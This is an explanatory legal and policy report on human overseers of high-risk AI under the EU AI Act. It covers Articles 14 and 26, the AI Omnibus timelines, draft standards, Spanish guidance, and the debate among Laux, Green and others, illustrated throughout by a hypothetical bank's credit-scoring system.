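# Human overseers of high-risk AI under the EU AI Act: who should hold the role, with what training and authority, and who is liable when oversight fails

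## What the AI Act says about human overseers and what it leaves open

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It prohibits some practices, imposes transparency rules on others, and sets its most detailed requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. One of those requirements is human oversight, which means that people must be able to monitor a high-risk system while it is running, reject its output and stop it. The Act refers to these people as "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned", where "natural person" means a human rather than a company. This report calls them "overseers".

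### High-risk systems, providers and deployers

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers systems that are products, or safety components of products, under the EU product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. It applies only where those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, exam marking, decisions on public benefits, asylum applications and remote biometric identification. Point 5(b) of that annex includes systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or give them a credit score, except those used to detect fraud.

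A hypothetical bank receives 10,000 loan applications a month from private customers and uses an AI system, bought from a software company, to recommend approving or refusing each one. The bank's lawyers might argue that the system is not high-risk, because Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, including some that only perform a preparatory task for a later assessment. They could say that a recommendation only prepares a decision that a member of staff then makes.

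A bank that uses AI to predict whether a particular applicant will repay does not escape the high-risk rules by putting a human at the end of the process. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies for the exemption, and such a prediction is hard to describe as anything but profiling. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 also exclude specific recommendations from the exemption because they play a "decisive role", whereas referring a member of staff to the relevant data could be preparatory.

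The Act splits the work between the provider and the deployer, both defined in Article 3. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, reproduces the definitions. The provider is the body that builds an AI system or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or starts using it itself under its own name. The deployer is the body that uses the system under its own authority. In the example, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank would also be a provider, and owe both sets of duties, if it had built the system for its own use, put its own name on the software company's system, or substantially modified that system.

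### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

Article 14 mostly concerns how the system is designed. Paragraph 1 requires providers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, but Article 14 does not define "effectively". The Act is more exacting about the system's own performance. Article 9(8) requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare its accuracy in the instructions. Article 14 has no comparable rules for human oversight. For example, it does not specify what share of the system's wrong recommendations an overseer should catch.

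Under Article 14(2), the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in ordinary use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These risks do not include the bank's own credit losses. An overseer who catches loans that would cost the bank money, but lets through refusals that discriminate against an ethnic minority, is therefore not fulfilling the purpose of Article 14.

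Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider builds some measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that hides the recommendation until the credit officer has opened the applicant's file. It identifies others for the deployer to implement, such as a rule that a second officer reviews refusals of large loans. A system may need one type or both. The provider must describe the measures in the instructions for use, under Article 13(3)(d), and assess in its technical documentation which ones the system needs. The software company therefore writes the first description of a job that people at the bank will do. It also has some commercial reason to limit that job, since extensive oversight makes its product more expensive to run.

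Under paragraph 4 of the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things.

| Point of Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | An example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions | Notice that refusals in one district have doubled since a software update |
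| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a plain "refuse" on the screen invites agreement |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of repayment or a rank among applicants |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve a loan that the system recommended refusing |
| (e) | Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Pause the recommendations and send new applications to staff |

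Point (b) describes automation bias as a possible tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, and singles out systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions.

The bank's system is of that kind, so point (b) matters more there than it would for a machine that acts alone. Yet the provider only has to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, not show that they resist it. The wording presupposes that awareness helps people resist, which is an empirical question.

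The provider must enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". This duty concerns the system and its documentation, so a software company can comply with every point of paragraph 4 even if nobody at the bank ever overrides a recommendation. Paragraph 5 requires at least two people to confirm a match in remote biometric identification, but it does not apply to credit scoring.

### Article 26: what the deployer must do

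The deployer, here the bank, must appoint the human overseers. Article 26(1) requires the bank to take technical and organisational measures to ensure that it uses the system in accordance with the instructions for use. This makes the software company's description of the oversight measures binding on the bank.

Article 26(2) is the central provision for the role. It requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The Act defines none of these four terms, but Article 14(4) gives them some content. A credit officer who may not approve a loan against the system's recommendation lacks the authority to override its output under point (d), and one who cannot interpret the score lacks the competence needed for point (c). Article 26(2) sets no minimum for training, background or staffing. It therefore leaves open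 whether a half-day course is enough, whether the officer needs a background in lending, statistics or discrimination law, and how many officers are needed for 10,000 applications.

Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and activities when they implement the oversight measures indicated by the provider. They must still implement those measures and meet their other duties under EU and national law. Within those limits, a bank, for example, can decide whether oversight is a full-time post or one task among many, which department it belongs to and whom the overseer reports to.

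Under Article 26(5), a financial institution fulfils its duty to monitor the system's operation by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law. Article 26(2) has no such provision, so an institution that complies with those rules must still assign overseers who meet the four criteria.

Like other deployers of credit-scoring systems, the bank must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the system. Under Article 27(1)(e), the assessment must describe how the bank implements human oversight. The bank then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, of the results. The authority can therefore see how the role is set up before it starts to operate, though only through the bank's own description. How much detail that description will contain depends partly on a questionnaire that the European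 Commission has not yet settled; *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* is a call for comments on a draft.

### A role without a legal status

The Act places its duties for high-risk systems on "operators", which Article 3(8) defines as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, but not overseers. Providers must equip overseers and deployers must assign them, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 addresses overseers directly or requires them to catch errors, report problems or refuse to work under impossible conditions.

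A deployer can be a natural person. A self-employed mortgage broker who uses a credit-scoring system in her business is a deployer, and if she also oversees the system, she holds both roles. A bank's credit officer is not the deployer, because the officer uses the system under the bank's authority.

The Act also sets no qualification for the role, requires no certificate and creates no public register of overseers. It sets no term of office, so the bank can move an overseer to another department within days of appointing her. It does not require the overseer to be independent of the managers whose lending targets the system serves.

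Article 28 of the AI Act sets detailed rules on independence and competence for notifying authorities, the national bodies that appoint and monitor the organisations that certify AI systems. A notifying authority must have no conflict of interest with the organisations it assesses, and the officials who take a decision must be different from those who carried out the assessment. The authority may not sell consultancy services, and it must have enough competent staff, with expertise, where applicable, in fields such as information technology, AI and law. The Act has no comparable rules for the overseer at the bank, who is supposed to prevent applicants from being wrongly refused. The logging rules also differ between overseers. For remote biometric identification, Article 12(3) requires the system to record who verified each result, while the general logging rules, which apply to the bank,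 do not mention the overseer's identity.

This lack of detail is defensible, because Annex III covers uses from exam marking to asylum, Annex I includes medical devices, and a single qualification for all of these overseers would probably suit none of them. The drawback is that the organisation that pays for the oversight, and benefits when it is quick, is also the first to judge what is "necessary".

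### When the rules begin to apply

None of this binds the bank yet, because the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act to delay the high-risk rules. For Annex III systems, including credit assessment, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, three days after its official publication. According to Recital 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, the dates moved partly because technical standards, national authorities and procedures were not ready on time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

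The Omnibus changed the dates but not the wording on human oversight. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks new and amended passages, and nothing in Article 14 is marked. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows no additions or deletions in Article 26(1) to (3), and the wording matches the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Three details in the amended text matter to anyone planning the role:

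- Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules reach a system that was already on the market or in service before the starting date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A bank that installs its system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone could stay outside Articles 14 and 26 for years. Whether retraining a credit model on new data counts as a significant design change is something Article 111 does not settle. Systems intended for public authorities get no such open-ended exemption: their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.
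- For the products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars, aircraft and trains, Articles 14 and 26 do not apply directly. Oversight requirements have to come through the law on those products instead. Mayer Brown notes that the Omnibus moved machinery into this group.
- For the other regulated products, Article 2(13) instructs the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 may be limited because product law already protects people at least as well. Article 14 is within that range and Article 26 is outside it. A hospital's duty to assign competent people therefore survives even if the Commission relaxes what the maker of a medical device must build in.

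### What standards and guidance add

European standards bodies are turning the requirements for providers into technical specifications. Providers have a legal incentive to follow them. In its standardisation request, the European Commission explains that once the Official Journal has cited a standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. Article 26 is outside that range too, so a finished standard on human oversight could help the software company prove that its product complies but could not give the bank a presumption that it chose the right people.

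In any case, no such standard is finished. The first AI Act standard to appear, announced in July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers providers' quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after a Commission decision on it appeared in the Official Journal.

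Human oversight has moved from one draft standard, prEN 18229-1, to a separate one, prEN 18229-3. Older documents point to the first, which was to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. The version released for comment in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. The German standards institute published the oversight draft on 7 August 2026 as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took public comments until 7 October. Under a fast track that the European standards bodies adopted for delayed AI standards, a draft that gets a positive response at this stage can skip the final vote. The comments are then held for the next edition, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the oversight draft takes that route, its first edition may be much like the August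 2026 text.

According to the table of contents that DIN publishes, the draft has clauses on how quickly a human must react, what to do where real-time intervention is technically impossible, overload, and reviewing who holds oversight assignments. It sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It also has a clause on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 covers only awareness of it. But the only headings on reviewers' competence and independence are in the part on remote biometric identification. The DIN project entry describes the standard as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, which in the example means the software company.

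The Commission's guidance has focused on other parts of the Act. Mayer Brown's July 2026 survey lists guidelines on risk classification, general-purpose AI models and transparency, but none on Article 14 or Article 26.

Spain's AI supervisor has addressed deployers more directly. The human oversight guide by AESIA (2025) grew out of a pilot scheme with companies. It is not legally binding, and the agency plans to update it in light of the Omnibus. The guide asks deployers to decide how much autonomy the system gets and to document that choice and the accompanying procedure. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action before it takes effect, even when the volume is high, which at the bank would mean all 10,000 applications a month. It also asks deployers to set up a governance structure that includes business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, to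 train everyone who interacts with the system, and then to evaluate whether they have absorbed the training.

The guide's most distinctive recommendation is a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds into the system to produce deliberately wrong outputs. The deployer can switch it on only in a test environment, and uses it before launch and in training to find out whether staff notice the errors. In one example close to the bank's situation, a system that proposes welfare payments suggests an amount out of line with a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot the error and enter the correct range. A similar exercise would show the bank whether its credit officers disagree with the system when they should, which a training certificate cannot show. However, AESIA sets no pass mark and does not say what should happen to an officer who misses most of the errors.

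The guide also goes beyond the Act in its commentary on automation bias, where AESIA places the "final responsibility" for a prediction or decision on the people who interact with the system. A credit officer could take this to mean that she is personally answerable for every refusal she confirms. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 makes her answerable, though employment law or national liability law might.

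A bank that wants to be ready by 2 December 2027 therefore has to work out for itself who should hold the role, what preparation that person needs, and how much power they should have to go against the system and, if necessary, the bank's own managers. It also needs to know whether the applicant, the bank, the software company or the overseer would bear the loss if the overseer confirmed a wrong refusal.

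## Institutionalised distrust: designing the role for overseers who may fail

The AI Act leaves the bank to decide who should oversee its system. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Johann Laux (2023) recommends that whoever designs the role should assume some overseers will lack the necessary skill or have reasons to do the job badly, and build in safeguards against both. Under this approach, the bank would not rely solely on finding excellent credit officers. Laux calls it institutionalised distrust, an idea he takes from democratic theory.

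### Trust, distrust and democracy

The criminologist John Braithwaite (1998) argued that distrust sours friendships and workplaces, but that the more trust there is in the world, the more likely somebody is to breach it. He proposed building distrust into institutions so deeply that people can safely trust each other in everyday life. Juries are one of his examples. When a court uses twelve jurors instead of one, he wrote in a passage that Laux quotes, "through numbers we institutionalize distrust that some jurors are corruptible". No juror has reason to feel insulted, because the court would want twelve jurors whoever they were.

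The sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, argued that democracies create a culture of trust by institutionalising distrust. Elections, independent courts and the separation of powers all assume that people in office may abuse their position. Citizens can then risk trusting them, because they have some protection if that trust is misplaced. Sztompka added that this works best when institutions use the safeguards sparingly, after significant breaches of trust. For example, the right to sue a builder makes it easier to hire a stranger, but if every customer sued, people would probably conclude that builders were dishonest.

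The historical record fits only part of this. The political theorist Mark Warren notes that liberal democracy grew out of distrust of traditional political and religious authorities, but adds that more democracy has meant more oversight of authorities and less trust in them. Sztompka himself later called it strange that trust in rulers and institutions had decayed while democracy spread across the world. Safeguards may make an institution more deserving of trust without making people trust it more.

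Surveys can measure how much people trust an institution, but its trustworthiness depends on whether it is competent and honest enough to deserve that trust. One can rise while the other falls. According to *Does political trust strengthen democracy?*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, democratic standards declined in Hungary after the 2010 election and in Poland after the 2015 election, while overall political trust increased, mostly among supporters of the ruling parties.

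The bank could produce a similar gap with one sentence in its refusal letters saying that a member of staff checked the application. Laux cites research finding that people initially trust an AI system more if they hear that a human is involved. The sentence could therefore win applicants' trust even if the staff confirm every recommendation without reading the file. Laux wants to make oversight more trustworthy and hopes that justified trust will follow.

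### Four areas of concern

Laux begins with evidence that people are unreliable overseers. Some show automation bias. Others show algorithm aversion, preferring a human prediction even when an algorithm has proved more accurate. In one experiment he cites, lay people followed advice more closely if they believed it came from an algorithm, but the effect was weaker among people with forecasting expertise. He infers that untrained overseers may defer too much to the system, while experts may lose accuracy by relying too much on themselves. By hiring more experienced credit officers, the bank might therefore only replace one kind of error with another. Laux acknowledges that researchers still dispute the evidence on these biases, and he thinks institutions need to test overseers on the particular system they use.

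A competent overseer may still do the job badly because she is bored or has too little time to form her own view. She may also have a financial incentive to do so, especially if she is an outside auditor whose client decides whether to hire her again.

Laux then distinguishes overseers by when they can act. In first-degree oversight, a person can change the outcome before the institution decides, like a credit officer who must confirm each recommendation before the bank replies to the applicant. In second-degree oversight, a person can only correct the decision afterwards, like an auditor who examines last month's refusals. The boundary is open to dispute, particularly where an officer has the formal power to disagree but no time to use it.

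Both kinds of overseer can lack competence or have the wrong incentives, which gives Laux four areas of concern. At the bank, they might look like this:

| | Lack of competence | Wrong incentives |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree oversight | A credit officer cannot tell which information the score leaves out | A credit officer has six minutes per application and a bonus for speed |
| Second-degree oversight | An auditor knows lending but not statistics, and misses a pattern of discrimination | An auditor reports to the head of lending, who wants a clean result |

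The table is useful mainly because the remedies differ. A statistics course would help the auditor who misses the pattern, but not the one who finds it and doesn't report it.

### The six principles at the bank

Laux condenses twelve democratic principles in Sztompka's work, such as periodic elections, independent courts and open communication, into six for human oversight.

Justification requires an institution to give reasons for its power, including evidence that the people who exercise it are competent. Before launch, the bank would write down why it wants to use the system and test how well its credit officers work with it. For example, it could give them 200 old applications, insert 40 recommendations that senior lenders consider wrong, and count how many the officers correct. Laux thought reading such a test into the 2021 draft of the AI Act would go too far, and the final Act does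 not expressly require one either.

Deciding what counts as wrong is harder. Everyone agrees that a safety system should prevent deaths, but people disagree about what makes a set of refusals fair. The bank also rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Laux warns that a written justification can create an illusion of certainty about such questions. If the bank reports that its officers restored "fairness" in 92% of test cases, that figure depends on a definition of fairness that someone at the bank chose.

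Periodical mandates limit how long a person holds a role. Laux applies them only to second-degree oversight, and chiefly to outside auditors who assess AI developers. Under Article 43(2) of the AI Act, the provider of a credit-scoring system assesses its conformity without an outside body, so at the bank these limits would instead apply to the internal auditors and consultants who review past decisions. The bank might appoint them for three years and should probably not be free to renew the appointment, since an auditor hoping for a second term has much the same reason to please the bank as a consultant hoping for another contract.

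Group decisions protect applicants from a single reviewer with bad motives, and a group may also know more than any one of its members. Laux argues that if the Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification is meant to make oversight more competent, the law should add a third person, because two are almost always too few to gain much from combining their judgements.

Adding a third credit officer can also make things worse. Suppose each officer independently corrects 60% of wrong refusals (the detection rate). Three officers deciding by majority will correct about 65% (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648). But if each officer's detection rate is only 40%, the majority will correct about 35%, fewer than one officer would alone.

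The bank could instead let any one of the three overturn a refusal. If each officer detects 40% of wrong refusals, the three together would then correct 78% of them (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). But this rule would also increase mistakes in the other direction. If each officer wrongly overturns 10% of correct refusals, the three together would wrongly overturn 27%. These figures assume that the officers err independently, which is doubtful when all three have seen the same "refuse" on their screens. Laux notes that groups sometimes amplify their members' errors and concludes that collective decisions need carefully designed decision rules.

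The limited competence of institutions means that each has a limited legal remit. For instance, the bank's audit team could examine refusals but not set the lending policy, so that it never audits its own choices. Laux would also like second-degree overseers with similar technical ability to check one another, possibly by competing in a market. He compares this to the rivalry between Airbus, whose automated systems could override the pilot's input, and Boeing, whose pilots could override the automation.

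The comparison is weak for auditors. Airlines have strong reasons to want a safe aircraft, whereas a bank that chooses and pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Competition could therefore recreate the incentive that leads Laux to recommend periodical mandates.

Justiciability and accountability mean that people can challenge a decision, if necessary in court, and that overseers have to answer for their failures. When Laux wrote, critics complained that the draft Act gave individuals no procedural rights. The final Act lets anyone who suspects an infringement complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85) and gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on Annex III systems, which can include loan refusals (Article 86). Neither article entitles the applicant to a new decision. A bank that followed the principle would also let the applicant appeal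 to someone who had not handled the application and had the power to approve the loan. Laux also raises the possibility of liability claims against overseers who fail through intent or negligence.

Transparency covers the oversight as well as the AI system. The bank would disclose whether a person really considers each application, whether that person uses another AI tool to do so, and how overseers performed in tests. Laux adds that lay people must be able to understand the information. An applicant would learn more from a notice that credit officers changed 30 of last month's 10,000 recommendations than from a statement that "human oversight is in place", although she would also need to know roughly how many were wrong.

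### What Laux expects the principles to achieve

This table rewords Laux's summary of the effects he expects. A plus means that a principle should help, a minus that it may do harm, and "uncertain" that he is especially unsure of the outcome.

| Principle | First-degree competence | Second-degree competence | First-degree incentives | Second-degree incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | + | + | + | + |
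| Periodical mandates | not applicable | − (uncertain) | not applicable | + |
| Collective decisions | + (uncertain) | + (uncertain) | + | + |
| Limited competence of institutions | not applicable | + (uncertain) | not applicable | + |
| Justiciability and accountability | + | + | + | + |
| Transparency | + | + | + | + |

These theoretical predictions give the direction of an effect but not its size. Laux is more confident about incentives than about competence, since all the uncertain entries and the only minus are in the competence columns. This matters for the bank because Laux treats automation bias as largely a problem of competence, so a conscientious credit officer with no bonus for speed may still agree with the system too often.

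Some of the plain pluses also look optimistic. Justification improves competence only if the bank acts on its test results, for example by retraining the officers or changing the screen. Appeals can teach credit officers only if the bank tells them which of their refusals it later reversed, and only some wrongly refused applicants will appeal.

The minus reflects a conflict between rotation and expertise. An auditor who stays for many years may become too close to the people whose work he reviews, but one who leaves early takes his knowledge of the system with him. Suppose a new auditor needs nine months to understand the bank's credit model. With a two-year mandate, he would work at full strength for 15 of 24 months (about 63%). With a five-year mandate, he would do so for 51 of 60 months (85%), but he would also have three more years to become friendly with the lending department.

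Laux proposes some rotation with a minimum standard of competence, but doesn't suggest a length for either. The bank could reduce the conflict by staggering the auditors' terms, so that an experienced auditor always works alongside a new one. This would be difficult for a small bank with only one auditor who understands the model.

### Does distrust of an office apply to an employee?

Laux based his article on the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act and the Council's and Parliament's amendments of 2022 and 2023. His main complaint still applies, because the final Act requires effective oversight without explaining how to achieve it. However, the 2021 proposal mentioned overseers' competence, training and authority only in a recital, but the final Act includes them in Article 26(2). A recital explains a law but does not bind anyone by itself. The Parliament also wanted Article 14(4)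 to discourage interventions that would increase risks or worsen the system's performance, but the final text leaves this out.

Laux also wrote mainly about public institutions, and claimed only that his principles might be relevant to private ones. There are good reasons to doubt that they apply to a bank. A minister has wide powers and may use them to stay in office, which is why democracies have elections and courts. A credit officer decides on loans within narrow rules, and her manager can move or dismiss her. She is also more likely to fail by agreeing with the system too readily than by abusing her power. Many of her bad incentives come from the bank, which decides how many applications she must handle and what it pays her for. Safeguards that applied only to her would not constrain the bank, which has more power than she does.

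It makes more sense to distrust the bank as a whole. It can refuse someone the money to buy a car or move house, and applicants cannot vote its directors out. In *On Speaking Softly and Carrying Big Sticks*, Braithwaite (1997) drew on research into how companies regulate themselves to argue for extending the separation of powers from public to private institutions.

His jury example also fits the credit officer better than elections do. Like her, jurors are ordinary people with a narrow task, and they may be biased or inattentive. Courts protect defendants from such failings without treating any particular juror as a suspect. But a jury may spend days on one case, and the bank has 10,000 applications a month. At six minutes each, reviewing every application once takes 1,000 hours a month, so a panel of three would take 3,000.

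Institutionalised distrust therefore also suits the bank if it applies to managers as well as credit officers. In practice, the bank would create an appeal route and publish test results before monitoring credit officers more closely.

### How checking people can backfire

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that more accountability does not necessarily produce more trust. British public services had acquired a dense system of targets, audits and reports. She reasoned that if this system were the remedy for a crisis of trust, there should have been signs of improvement, but accusations had multiplied. She thought that targets distorted professional work and made people answer to regulators more than to the public they served. She also argued that no system of checks could remove the need for trust, because someone has to trust the checkers.

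If a bank measures how often a credit officer overrides its AI system, she may override a few recommendations each week to reach the expected number. If it requires a written reason for every override, she may agree with the system to avoid the paperwork. In both cases, the bank's records would look better, but its decisions might be worse.

A laboratory experiment supports part of O'Neill's concern. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired participants as a "principal" and an "agent". The agent received 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for each one. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice free or require a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if one was set, so requiring a minimum should have earned the principal more points.

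Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them. With a required minimum of 5 points, agents gave an average of 12.2, compared with 25.1 when the principal left them free. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 17.5 and 23.0. With a minimum of 20, the difference nearly disappeared (25.4 and 26.7). Most of those who reacted negatively told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw the principal's decision as a sign of distrust.

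Like the principal, the bank can require a visible minimum but not real attention. A rule that officers must keep each file open for two minutes might lead some of them to stop at two minutes. The weakest controls did the most damage in the experiment, which suggests a token requirement could be worse than none. However, the agents were deciding how generous to be in a short game, and nobody depended on them to notice an error. The experiment measured willingness, so it cannot show whether checks would make a tired credit officer better or worse at spotting a wrong refusal.

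Laux could reply that the experiment suggests people resent a control partly because someone chose to impose it on them. When the experimenters set the minimum of 10, agents gave more than when the principal had chosen it. A check that applies to every officer and auditor under a published rule should therefore cause less resentment than one that a manager introduces for a particular team. This is also a reason to set the checks before the system goes live, rather than after someone has made a mistake.

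Laux could also point out that his proposal is meant to protect the applicant. Even if checks make credit officers feel less trusted, they may be worth having if they prevent enough wrong refusals. This reply depends on evidence that the checks do so, and Laux writes that the effect of incentives on overseers needs more research.

Sztompka's point about using distrust sparingly suggests a compromise. The bank could continuously check a small random sample of decisions, and investigate an individual credit officer only when the sample revealed a serious problem. But wrong refusals are hard to see, so a bank that waits for a serious breach before looking closely may never find one.

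Braithwaite (2006), in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, argues that a hierarchy can never settle who checks the checkers, because each new guardian at the top needs another above. He would arrange the guardians in a circle, where each can check the others. At the bank, the credit officer, her manager and the audit team may all answer to the same board. If the board wants more refusals and fewer questions, another internal layer will not help. A circle would also include those outside the board's control, such as a court, the market surveillance authority, journalists and consumer groups.

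This does not remove the need for trust, as O'Neill would point out, but applicants would no longer have to place all of it in one body. Braithwaite also cites a survey of 25 restorative justice programmes, in which offenders, victims and others meet to agree how to repair a harm. It found that participants' accountability to each other achieved more in practice than accountability to the courts and prosecutors above them. Criminal justice differs greatly from consumer credit, but the bank could similarly have officers explain a sample of refusals to colleagues who handle appeals, instead of filling in another form.

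### Ben Green's alternative

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that the overseer should be the main safeguard. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, he concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Laux reports that Green also doubts whether training can solve this problem, partly because institutions tend to introduce an algorithm when it already outperforms people at the task.

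Green also argues that human oversight policies can do harm by legitimising faulty systems. Officials may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise reject, since they expect a person to catch its mistakes. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the software company can blame that person.

An example with invented figures shows how this could happen at the bank. Suppose that, without human review, the bank would reject any system that wrongly refused more than 300 loan applicants a month. Because credit officers will check the recommendations, the board accepts a cheaper system that wrongly refuses 500. The officers correct 20% of those errors, so 400 people are still wrongly refused, at least 100 more than under the stricter rule.

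Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the use and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. If the evidence did not exist, the agency would have to produce it through experiments. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

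Laux agrees with much of this. His principle of justification draws directly on Green's proposal, and he writes that demonstrably ineffective oversight is not trustworthy. The main difference is that Laux keeps the overseer at the centre and uses institutions to improve her performance, while Green wants to regulate algorithms mainly through the decision to adopt them. Laux also sees human oversight as essentially a way of keeping people in control of technology. If that control matters in itself, a low detection rate is a reason to improve the role but may not be a reason to give it up. Green could answer that a credit officer who cannot recognise a wrong refusal does not have control.

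Laux's and Green's approaches would lead to different actions if the bank tested its officers before launch and they corrected only 10% of the wrong refusals. Under Laux's approach, the bank might change the working conditions, add reviewers and test again. Under Green's, it could not count the officers as a safeguard and would have to show that the system was acceptable with almost all of its errors uncorrected. The bank could combine the two approaches by redesigning the role first and dropping the system if the redesign fails. But someone has to decide when it has failed, and the bank may be reluctant to do so because it has already paid for the software.

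Green wrote about governments, so applying his proposal to a private bank would require another source of approval, perhaps a financial supervisor. The AI Act requires the bank to send the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the market surveillance authority, but the bank does not have to wait for the authority to approve them.

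## Deciding where in the process the human stands

Before the bank tests its credit officers or decides how many should review each case, it has to decide when in the process they can act. A credit officer could decide every application, with the AI system's recommendation as advice. The system could instead decide alone while a monitor watches and steps in when something looks wrong, or a reviewer could examine decisions after applicants receive them. The bank can combine these positions, but each stops different errors.

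### What each position can prevent

Suppose a software update makes the system misread payslips from one large employer, and it starts recommending refusal for about 20 people a day who should get a loan. A credit officer who opens one of their files may notice that the income is wrong and approve the loan before the applicant hears anything. But if eight officers share the work, each sees only two or three of these files a day, and perhaps none realises that the errors have a common cause.

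A monitor with a chart of refusals by employer could spot the problem within a day or two and stop the system, but would not notice a single wrong refusal, because one more refusal hardly changes the chart. A reviewer who reads a sample at the end of the month might find the fault and reopen the cases, but by then some applicants will have lost the car or flat they wanted the loan for.

| Position | What happens if the person does nothing | What she can prevent | What she is likely to miss |
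|---|---|---|---|
| Credit officer who decides each case | No decision leaves the bank | An individual wrong refusal | Patterns across many files |
| Monitor of automated decisions | The system's decision goes out | Further harm from a fault that affects many applicants | Single errors, and faults that no chart or alarm shows |
| Reviewer after the decision | The decision stands | Repetition of the error, and some of its later effects | Harm that happens before the review |

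The second column uses a distinction from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). A person's role is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without her, and corrective if the process runs by default but she can prevent or change the result. These roles correspond to "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", common terms that people use inconsistently. An older scale of automation puts a computer that acts only with human approval one level below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step is a change in kind, because the computer can now act without the human's approval.

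Failures of oversight are easier to notice when people decide each case than when they monitor an automated system. If half the credit officers are ill, applications pile up and their manager soon notices. But an automated system keeps sending refusals when its monitor is ill, and nobody may realise that oversight has stopped. A monitor who is at work may also lose attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of an interdisciplinary seminar, points out that people are poor at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring.

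The bank could also hold each day's decisions until six o'clock so that someone can review them. Baum and Laux classify decisions that an institution releases only after such a review as corrective oversight with a delay. This fits poorly with their own definition, because the batch cannot go out without the review. The reviewer is part of the decision if the letters wait for her, but a monitor if they go out at six o'clock even when nobody has looked.

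### Is the person who decides also an overseer?

Before the bank can assign oversight under Article 26(2), it needs to know which of its staff count as overseers. In his 2023 article, Laux counts anyone who can influence the initial decision as a first-degree overseer, including both the credit officer and a content moderator at Meta who decides whether a post stays online.

The later paper, by Baum and Laux, narrows the term "overseer" to someone who is "systematically prepared" to monitor a system, and in a position to do so and to intervene, in order to substantially reduce the risks from AI. The overseer's role does not make her a necessary step in the decision. An officer who must click "approve" in every case is part of the decision process, but this alone does not make her an overseer. She can hold both roles, but oversight requires its own preparation and powers.

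Their main reason for the narrower definition is that a person who runs a process may be too involved in it to question it. The credit officer has to keep applications moving, and the system helps her do so. The narrower definition also prevents the bank from presenting approvals given without real scrutiny as oversight.

However, the wording of the AI Act fits the broader definition better. Article 14(4)(b) singles out systems that provide recommendations for decisions by people, which would be odd if the people who take those decisions were not overseers. Article 14(5) is even harder to reconcile with the narrower definition, because it is part of the Act's article on human oversight and requires at least two people to confirm a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, which makes them a step in the process. Baum and Laux write that they do not aim to explain the Act's own terms,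 but they do draw conclusions about what Article 14 demands.

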